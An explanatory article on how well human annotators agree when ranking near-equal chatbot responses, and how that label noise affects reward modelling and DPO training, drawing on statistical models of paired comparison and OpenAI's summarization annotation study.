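# Annotator agreement and label noise when ranking responses of nearly equal quality

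## How human comparisons and human-written answers become training data

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge but does not teach it to answer requests consistently well. Developers train it to do so in a second stage, post-training, partly using data from annotators, who are paid to compare, rate or write responses. Annotators produce demonstrations by writing responses for the model to imitate, and preference labels by recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

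Preference labels are known to be unreliable when two responses are close in quality. Annotators often choose different winners, so the recorded label depends partly on which annotator happened to judge the pair. The harm this does depends on how the training algorithm uses the labels. It is hard to determine how common such disagreement is in a given dataset, because researchers measure agreement in several ways that are not directly comparable.

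OpenAI used both human-written answers and human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a model it published in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used those rankings to train a second model to predict which output an annotator would prefer.

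### Imitating an answer

Training on demonstrations goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the annotator's response to it, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\pi$ is the model. The probability that the model generates exactly $y$ when given $x$ is $\pi(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. The model generates one word or word fragment at a time, so $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ is a sum with one term for each. A word in the annotator's response adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

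The formula doesn't measure the quality of $y$. Training moves the model toward careless demonstrations in the same way as careful ones, and the data contain no worse response to move it away from.

### Learning from a comparison

A preference label records only an order. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other one (winner and loser). The older way to use such labels is to fit a reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the response's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that comes, for a single labelled pair, to

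$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \text{where } s_w = r_\phi(x,y_w) \text{ and } s_l = r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred response and the other one, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all labelled pairs. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the pair's loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance of that preference is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

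Only the difference between the two scores counts, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the SFT model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the SFT model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

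Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the labels themselves. The loss for one pair keeps its shape, but the scores now come from the language model:

$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \text{where } s_w = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)} \text{ and } s_l = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

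$\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the model being trained, and the reference $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the new model is to produce a response than the old one was, and $\beta$ times that logarithm is the response's score.

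A DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label. This weighting makes sense when the label is right, but it also gives mistaken labels, where the annotator picked the worse response, a large share of the influence on the update.

Both pairwise losses use only the order of the two responses, so a response that is far better and one that is slightly better are both labeled $y_w$.

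Each comparison provides little information. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard reason for collecting them anyway, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raghavendra and colleagues write that demonstrations tend to need experts and time but show the desired behavior directly, while comparisons may be easier to get but give less direct supervision. The standard reason doesn't show that people find it easy to choose between two good answers.

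Pairs of nearly equal quality are not rare. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because labels on other models' outputs transfer less well. Two outputs from one model are often similar. To illustrate how noisy this kind of collection can be, he reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between, whose content was nearly identical. He also points out that the chosen response may be wrong, since it only has to beat the alternative, which may be wrong too.

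### Formats of comparison

The simplest format is forced choice, in which the annotator must pick A or B. Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of different models, adds a button for a tie. Other projects ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI developer Anthropic. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. The Anthropic researchers still reduced each rating to a binary label before training a reward model on it.

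A third approach is to rank several responses at once. The InstructGPT contractors ordered between four and nine responses per prompt. An ordering of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Some datasets collect a separate rating for each response instead of comparisons. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The order of a pair then follows from the two scores, unless they are equal.

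The format determines how annotators record a close call, a pair in which they see at most a slight difference. If they must pick one response, their choice is nearly random, but it looks like every other label in the finished dataset. A tie button or a "slightly better" grade at least marks the pair as doubtful. Ranking nine responses, by contrast, usually forces annotators to order some that are almost equal in quality.

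### Measuring agreement

Measuring how often annotators disagree requires paying a second annotator to label the same items, and most projects don't. Ouyang and colleagues say that, for cost reasons, most of their comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. The first HelpSteer dataset also had one annotator per response. Wang and colleagues used at least three for its successor because their early trials suggested that agreement mattered a great deal for training.

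An agreement figure therefore tends to come from a small subset of items that several annotators share. Many standard measures assume that every annotator labelled every item, so *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, a 2022 methods paper, offers an estimator for data in which each annotator labelled only some of them. Small subsets also make agreement figures less certain. For example, an agreement rate of 73% on 200 shared pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

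Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It is easy to grasp and easy to misread, because two people who guess at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines it as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each option. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

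The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If annotators use two options equally often, by chance both say A a quarter of the time and both say B a quarter of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46. If they also have a tie option, use all three answers equally often, and agree on 63% of items, chance agreement falls to one third and kappa is (0.63 − 0.333)/0.667, or about 0.45. Kappa is nearly the same in both cases, even though raw agreement differs by ten percentage points.

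Raw agreement can look alarmingly low when annotators choose among four options. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, three annotators independently chose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and exactly two agreed on 52.54%, so any two annotators agreed 56.7% of the time on average. Uniform guessing would give 25%. If annotators used the four labels equally often, kappa would be 0.42, not far below the kappa for the two-option case with 73% agreement.

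Kappa can be low despite high agreement when annotators choose one option most of the time, because the agreement expected by chance is then also high. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on one set of yes-or-no labels, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.25. Figures like these arise when about 92% of the labels are the same. Gwet's AC, which estimates chance agreement in a way less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.88 on the same labels. The problem is minor in plain A-or-B comparisons with shuffled positions, because annotators choose each option about equally often. It can return on graded scales, where annotators may use one or two grades for most responses.

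For those scales researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement more the further apart the two answers are. Wang and colleagues chose the quadratic form, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance, reasoning that a 0 against a 4 is a much worse conflict than a 0 against a 1. That is reasonable for ratings, but on a graded comparison it can hide the disagreement that matters for training. On the eight-point scale, 4 means that A is barely better and 5 means that B is barely better. A quadratic penalty counts a conflict between these neighboring points at 1/49 of the maximum, even though the two annotators have given opposite answers once the scale is converted to a binary label.

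### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement measures whether annotators are consistent. Whether they are right is a separate matter, as James stresses, and two annotators can share a mistake. Still, under simple assumptions one figure converts into the other. Suppose that one of two responses really is better, that each annotator picks it with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability $p^2$, or when both are wrong, with probability $(1-p)^2$, because with two options there is only one way to be wrong. So

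$$P_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2P_o-1}}{2}$$

where the second expression solves the first for an annotator who does better than chance. With two equally used options, $2P_o - 1$ is also Cohen's kappa.

| Agreement between two annotators | Cohen's kappa | Implied accuracy $p$ | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
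| 85% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 8% |

On these assumptions, an agreement rate of 65% means that 23% of the labels are wrong, which is lower than the 35% disagreement rate. That is still a high error rate, but the labels retain a good deal of signal. A model can also agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If it always chose the better response, it would match a 77%-accurate annotator 77% of the time, while two such annotators would match each other only 65% of the time.

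Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this pattern in simulation. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random according to the same underlying probabilities, and a simple classifier was trained on 1,000 of their labels. On fresh items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the classifier agreed with them at about 0.35. The classifier had access to every variable that the annotators' choices depended on. When the researchers withheld a variable that strongly affected those choices, the classifier's higher agreement could disappear.

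Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Lambert lists several biases that annotators share, including preferences for longer responses, certain formatting, a strong opening, and answers that flatter the user's stated beliefs. James adds that a homogeneous group of experts may agree well while amplifying a shared bias, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing everyone toward the same superficial cue. Suppose that on a fifth of pairs the worse response is longer and every annotator prefers it for its length, while on the remaining pairs each annotator is right 85% of the time, independently. Two annotators will then agree on about 80% of pairs. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 88%, but the real accuracy is 68%.

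Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive an upper bound on annotator accuracy that holds even when annotators make the same mistakes. They assume only that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. Two annotators who are each right with probability $p$ then agree with probability at least $p^2$, so $p$ can be no higher than the square root of the agreement rate, which is 0.81 for 65% agreement and 0.92 for 85%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because annotators who all follow the same irrelevant cue can agree perfectly and still be right only half the time.

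The conversion also assumes that every pair is equally hard, but real datasets mix easy pairs with close ones. If half the pairs are easy and every annotator labels them correctly, while everyone guesses on the close half, agreement is 100% on the easy pairs and 50% on the close ones. Overall agreement is 75%, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 85%. The true average accuracy is 75%, and all the errors are in the close pairs, where half the labels are wrong.

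## Why agreement falls as two responses get closer

Annotators disagree more on close pairs even when they are all careful. Each person's judgment varies slightly from one occasion to the next, enough to reverse a close comparison. People also give different weights to qualities such as accuracy and brevity. When the format doesn't allow a tie, annotators who see no difference must still choose, so they may choose based on something other than quality.

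### Random error in judgment

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) covers people's comparisons of weights, handwriting specimens or children's drawings. Thurstone observed that the same person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes varies around a most common value, which he took as the object's position on the scale. He called the standard deviation of these impressions the object's "discriminal dispersion."

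On any one occasion, the observer prefers whichever object makes the stronger impression. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the two positions, $D_1$ and $D_2$ the dispersions, and $r$ the correlation between the two fluctuations. The probability of preferring the first object is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_1-S_2}{\sqrt{D_1^2+D_2^2-2rD_1D_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The result is 50% when the positions coincide and approaches 100% as they move apart.

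The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* explains, replacing Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one produces it. If two annotators share the same underlying scores and the better response leads by $d$, each of them picks it with probability $\sigma(d)$. Putting that accuracy into the earlier formula for agreement gives

$$P_o = \sigma(d)^2 + \bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)^2$$

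| Score gap $d$ | Chance that one annotator picks the better response | Expected agreement between two | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

Agreement can fall even when annotators are careful. The model assumes the same amount of random error on every pair, yet two equally attentive annotators can agree 91% of the time on one pair and 53% on another. For small gaps, expected agreement is roughly $50\%$ plus $d^2/8$, so as the gap shrinks, agreement gets close to chance well before each annotator's accuracy does.

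The correlation $r$ matters when two responses share most of their text. An annotator in a generous mood thinks better of both, and the shift cancels out of the comparison. Thurstone considered it safe to set $r$ to zero for complex specimens such as handwriting, but $r$ may be higher for two drafts that differ in a single sentence, because a misreading of the shared text affects both impressions equally. If both dispersions are 1 and the positions differ by 0.5, expected agreement is 54% when $r$ is 0 and 77% when $r$ is 0.9. So responses with nearly identical wording are not always hard to compare. For example, careful annotators may reliably spot a wrong date in one of them.

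If random error were the only cause of disagreement, annotators would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of self-consistency. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, the model had written one answer with access to personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first graded their preferred response "much better" and 58.6% when they had graded it "slightly better".

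Each participant was compared only with himself or herself, so differences in taste between people can't explain these reversals. But with only 29 "slightly better" pairs and 46 "much better" pairs, a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance. The scale also offered "about the same", so some of the changed answers may have been ties.

More surprisingly, participants did not repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgments, perhaps because people sometimes have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position* using PRISM, a dataset in which people scored individual responses on a 100-point scale. They examined 44 cases in which the same annotator's scores for identical responses differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave a plain greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral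 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that in 14 the annotator had constructed one on the spot. Models like Thurstone's treat both as variation around a true score. The cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Inattention could instead explain the inconsistencies, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

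### Different weights on the same qualities

Thurstone extended his law from a single observer to a group, but he assumed that prejudices about particular features of the items being compared did not split the group. Annotators who compare chatbot answers can easily violate that assumption.

In an invented example, response A is more accurate and response B is more concise. Two annotators agree completely on how accurate and how concise each response is, but the first gives accuracy a weight of 55% and conciseness 45%, while the second does the reverse.

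| Pair | A's lead in accuracy | B's lead in conciseness | A's overall lead for annotator 1 | A's overall lead for annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 2 points | 2 points | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Clear | 4 points | 2 points | +1.3 | +0.7 |

The two annotators choose different responses in the close pair, but both choose A in the clear pair. In general, if A leads by $a$ points in accuracy and B leads by $c$ points in conciseness, an annotator prefers A when their weight on accuracy is greater than $c/(a+c)$. That cutoff is 50% for the close pair, which is between the two annotators' weights, and 33% for the clear pair, which is below both weights. Neither annotator made a mistake, and each would make the same choices again next week.

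The larger the trade-off between two responses, the larger the overall gap at which annotators can still disagree. If both leads were 10 points, annotator 1 would favor A by a full point and annotator 2 would favor B by the same amount. The pair is evenly matched on average, but each annotator sees a clear winner, so more careful work would not remove the disagreement.

The weight annotators give to each quality may also depend on whether they rate responses or compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate responses individually from 1 to 7 and, separately, to compare them in pairs. The order implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison in only 40.6% of 500 cases, and chance would give about 33%. In one example, annotators who compared the two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them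 individually marked the dense one down.

In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of cases, while the two methods picked opposite winners in 14%. The mismatched pairs were closer in quality than the matched ones, and annotators' direct comparisons of them varied more, which fits the weighting account.

If different weights cause a disagreement, a written criterion should reduce it. An instruction to put accuracy first would lead both annotators in the invented example to choose A. Discussion could also reduce disagreement if the annotators settled on common weights. In an experiment on creative writing described in *DMoERM* (2024), three annotators ranked texts directly, while another group first scored each text on five named qualities, including readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. The second group agreed more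 on the overall preference, and even more on the individual qualities, as one would expect if people see the same strengths but weight them differently.

However, the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Scoring five qualities also makes annotators read more closely, which could reduce random error without changing how much weight anyone gives each quality. The researchers also didn't report whether the gain disappeared on pairs of equal quality. It should, because annotators can't use a criterion to identify the better response when neither is better. A tie-breaking rule such as "choose the shorter one" would still raise agreement on these pairs, but the labels would then record length rather than quality.

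### Choosing without seeing a difference

Some differences are too small for an annotator to notice, but a forced choice still requires an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators six grades of preference and an option to reject both responses, but no tie. They wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder at minor differences. There is some evidence that this worked, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had received equal helpfulness ratings.

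Other differences between the responses, such as their order on the screen, can influence the remaining choices. In the same dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Of that 5.1-point difference, 3.7 points came from the "slightly better" grade. A bias toward the last response read would produce this pattern if it mainly affected close calls. But the second responses had also received higher helpfulness ratings more often, and the researchers note that stronger models may have written more of them.

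Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found the opposite lean, with annotators preferring the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The same annotators also gave the first responses slightly better scores when they rated responses one at a time on another occasion, so a difference in quality is again enough to explain the lean.

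A better test is to swap the positions of the two responses and see whether the choice changes. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, did this with people on 750 pairs. For each position, they counted how often annotators chose the response shown there in both arrangements, which would happen about 25% of the time with random guessing. The higher of the two figures was 20%, so annotators stuck with neither position more often than they would have by guessing. Annotators with perfectly steady preferences would have scored 0% for both positions, so these annotators were still quite inconsistent.

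Other irrelevant cues had more influence. When annotators saw a false claim that most people preferred one response, they followed it 47% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Length made almost no difference in this experiment, where annotators chose the longer response 52% of the time.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the positions swapped. On average, human verdicts stayed the same in more than 90% of these. Annotators could decline to name a winner, which may have kept them from choosing at random in many close cases. These studies give little evidence of a large order effect in people, though none examines the closest pairs separately.

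The connection between closeness and order is clearer when language models are the judges. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping two responses was more likely to reverse GPT-4's verdict when their scores were closer. Newer models still have this problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight model judges and found that order affected most of them, usually in favor of the answer presented as Version B. It also reports that some verdicts changed after a swap. These results make it plausible that a weak cue decides close comparisons, but they don't show that human annotators respond to the same cue.

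The order of the responses can inflate agreement, as a shared preference for length can. Suppose two responses are equally good, but appearing first adds 1 point to a response's score. Two annotators will agree 61% of the time if they see the same order and 39% of the time if they see opposite orders. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator brings the average back to 50%. Shuffling doesn't help with length or formatting, which stay with the response wherever it appears.

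### Models that include ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for indifference, so statisticians extended it. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model adds a threshold $\eta$, which represents the smallest difference a judge can perceive. In terms of the score gap $d$ between A and B, the formulas in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics become

$$P(A)=\sigma(d-\eta), \qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d-\eta), \qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A)-P(B)$$

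A response must now overcome the threshold to win. If $\eta$ is zero, ties vanish and the ordinary model returns.

Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It links the chance of a tie to the two chances of winning, using a rule that *Paired comparisons with ties* gives as

$$P(\text{tie}) = \nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

where $\nu$ controls how readily judges declare ties. Both models make ties most common when the responses are equal, but they differ in how quickly ties disappear. Setting $\eta$ to 1 and $\nu$ to 1.72 makes the two tie rates match at a gap of zero:

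| Score gap $d$ | Ties under Rao–Kupper | Ties under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 38% | 43% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |

The choice of model also affects agreement when researchers discard ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining choices have the same odds as before, so two annotators still agree 61% of the time at a gap of 1. Under Rao and Kupper's, the threshold removes the most doubtful choices, and agreement among the rest rises to 69%. Under both models, agreement stays at 50% when the gap is zero.

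Assuming the same threshold for everyone is a simplification. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts comparing images declared ties at rates ranging from 0% to 25.7%. One person may therefore declare a tie where another names a winner, even if both perceive the same small difference. Annotators who declared ties more often also agreed less with the group, which the study attributes to excessive ties hiding real differences in quality.

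*A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) argues, contrary to Wang and colleagues, that judges who can't tell two items apart should declare a tie, because a model without ties wastes the information in those answers. Both arguments have merit. Forced choices can recover faint preferences when several people judge the same pair, since random errors tend to cancel out, but with only one annotator per pair, a faint preference can't be distinguished from a guess.

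### Evidence for a gradual decline

The random-error model predicts that agreement falls smoothly toward 50% as two responses get closer in quality. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) offers a partial check. Its annotators scored arguments individually and also compared them in pairs. The argument with the higher individual score won 75% of all comparisons and 84.3% of those in which the scores differed by more than 0.5, so the rate for closer pairs must have been below 75%. However, these figures compare majority verdicts with separately collected scores, and two rates can't show whether the decline is smooth. A stricter test would measure agreement between annotators at several levels of difficulty, as OpenAI did for pairs of summaries.

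Dsouza and Kovatchev's results seem to count against closeness as the main explanation. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, both by rating each response and by comparing the two. If some pairs were hard to judge because the responses were so close, one would expect the students to disagree about the same pairs in both formats. But the amount of disagreement on a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. The researchers concluded that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair.

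But their measure is not well suited to close calls. In the comparison task, they called a pair ambiguous only if the two annotators' answers were at least three steps apart on a five-point scale, as when one found A much better and the other found B slightly better. Two annotators who slightly preferred opposite responses were only two steps apart, so the typical disagreement on a close call didn't count. In the rating task, they measured disagreement about the quality of a single response, which can be large even when the gap between the two responses is obvious. With just two annotators per item, chance also strongly affects which items show disagreement. The low correlation is good evidence that the format changes how people judge, but it doesn't rule out the predicted decline in agreement as responses get closer.

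## Pairs of summaries and chat replies: OpenAI 2020 and Anthropic 2022

OpenAI measured agreement at several levels of difficulty while training models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries. In 2022, Anthropic published a dataset of chat comparisons collected with much less supervision of annotators. The models that wrote the responses in both datasets are long out of date, but researchers still use the labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained new models on both.

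### How OpenAI supervised its annotators

In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, annotators had approved of summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They discussed disagreements with a small group of annotators and then wrote instructions for a larger one.

The researchers recruited the larger group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid by the hour. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

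For each pair, the annotator first wrote down, without seeing the original post, what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who had already read the post might miss. The annotator then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

Most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the pool to estimate agreement and to show annotators where they had disagreed. They also ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Because the researchers trained and selected annotators to agree with them, the agreement figures partly measure how well annotators had learned the researchers' standards.

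### Agreement on easy and hard pairs

The main figures come from pairs of summaries by one 1.3-billion-parameter model that had learned only from human-written summaries. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. These margins are one standard error, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Annotators agreed with each other on only 68.6% of pairs from a model of this kind. The three figures probably cover different people or pairs, because otherwise annotators should not agree with researchers so much more often than with each other.

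Stiennon and colleagues ignored the confidence ratings when calculating agreement with researchers, and they excluded pairs on which either person was indifferent. Excluding those pairs removed many of the ones closest in quality, so agreement across all pairs was probably lower.

The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% of the time on the easiest. In the hardest pairs, both summaries came from a single model trained by reinforcement learning and were generated at high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. The easiest pairs compared the Reddit poster's own summary with a high-temperature summary from a model trained only on human-written summaries.

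Annotators' agreement with researchers ranged more widely, from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient annotators on the easiest pairs. The researchers' agreement with each other is a cleaner measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on the annotators' proficiency.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 65% agreement corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2 and 80% to a gap of about 2.1. The 65% could also be an average over a set in which 30% of the pairs were obvious and annotators guessed on the rest.

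Results from two 6.7-billion-parameter models provide some further evidence that annotators agree less on harder pairs. Annotators agreed on 70.8% ± 2.6% of pairs from the model trained only on human-written summaries, and on 60.4% ± 5.9% of pairs from the model that had also learned from human comparisons. This may be because training toward a high reward score made the second model's summaries better and more alike, but the margins are wide enough that chance could also explain the drop.

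Some hard pairs involved a trade-off. In one example, a woman planning her wedding fears that shopping for a dress without her mother will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble organizing her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but covers only the fear of crying. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

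The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but they also said there were no fixed rules for such trade-offs. Stiennon and colleagues chose the example to illustrate this conflict, so it can't show how common such conflicts were.

### What discussion changed

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed with each other. If those cases began as ordinary disagreements, most of them did not reflect fixed differences in taste. For example, one person may have missed an invented detail and changed their mind when a colleague pointed it out.

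But some researchers may have deferred to a confident colleague, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many pairs they discussed, how they chose them, or whether they agreed more often on new pairs afterward. A stronger test would be to have each researcher judge the same pairs again privately a few weeks later, or to compare the agreed answers with those of someone who had not joined the discussion.

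### Combining three labels

For training pairs with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

That gain is close to what independent errors would produce. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard and that researchers are no more accurate than annotators. An agreement rate of 72% then means that each person is right with probability $p = 0.83$. The majority of three is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

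$$3p^2 - 2p^3 = 0.92$$

If the majority vote is right 92% of the time and a researcher is right 83% of the time, the two would agree on about 78% of pairs, since 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78. If the researchers were always right, a single annotator would be 72% accurate and the majority vote 81% accurate.

The same calculation works for the other groups of pairs on which Stiennon and colleagues compared one annotator with several. With $\kappa = 2P_o - 1$, as before, the predicted agreement between the majority vote of three annotators and a fourth annotator is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\kappa(3-\kappa)$.

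| Source of the summaries | Compared with | One annotator | Majority | Predicted for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Researcher | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| 1.3B model, human-written summaries only | Researcher | 77.7% | 84.4% | 84% |
| 1.3B model, human-written summaries only | Another annotator | 68.6% | 74.4% | 74% |
| 6.7B model, human-written summaries only | Another annotator | 70.8% | 73.1% | 77% |
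| 6.7B model, also trained on comparisons | Another annotator | 60.4% | 66.0% | 65% |
| 6.7B model, news articles | Another annotator | 66.9% | 74.5% | 72% |

The majorities outside the first row had three or more members, and their standard errors range from 2 to almost 8 points. The predictions fit well, but the figures are too uncertain to rule out a moderate number of shared errors. Annotators could also discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room, so their labels may not have been fully independent.

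The gain is evidence against one explanation of the disagreement, that annotators were right on 44% of pairs and guessed on the other 56%. In that case, one annotator would have agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and so would a majority of three, because combining guesses doesn't make them more accurate. Annotators must therefore have leaned toward the researchers' preferred answer on at least some of the disputed pairs.

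OpenAI still usually collected one label per pair, because it wanted to label as many pairs as possible. Labeling one pair three times takes as much annotator time as labeling three pairs once each. In a separate test, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that tripling it would add roughly 1.7 points. The researchers didn't report training a reward model on pairs with three labels each, so their results don't show which use of annotator time was better.

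Training on many pairs also averages out some of the noise. On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the larger reward model matched an annotator 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than two annotators matched each other. The annotators' majority vote matched an individual annotator 74.4% of the time.

### Keeping the doubtful labels

The researchers used the confidence ratings to try removing doubtful labels. For each annotator, they found the confidence level above which they expected the annotator's labels to match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than labels above it, but removing them made the model less accurate. Leaving out the annotators with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

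This is reasonable if low-confidence labels are right more often than not. A label that is right 60% of the time still gives the reward model some information, which is lost if the label is removed. Pure guesses would give no information about quality, so the finding suggests that these annotators usually did better than guessing even when they felt unsure.

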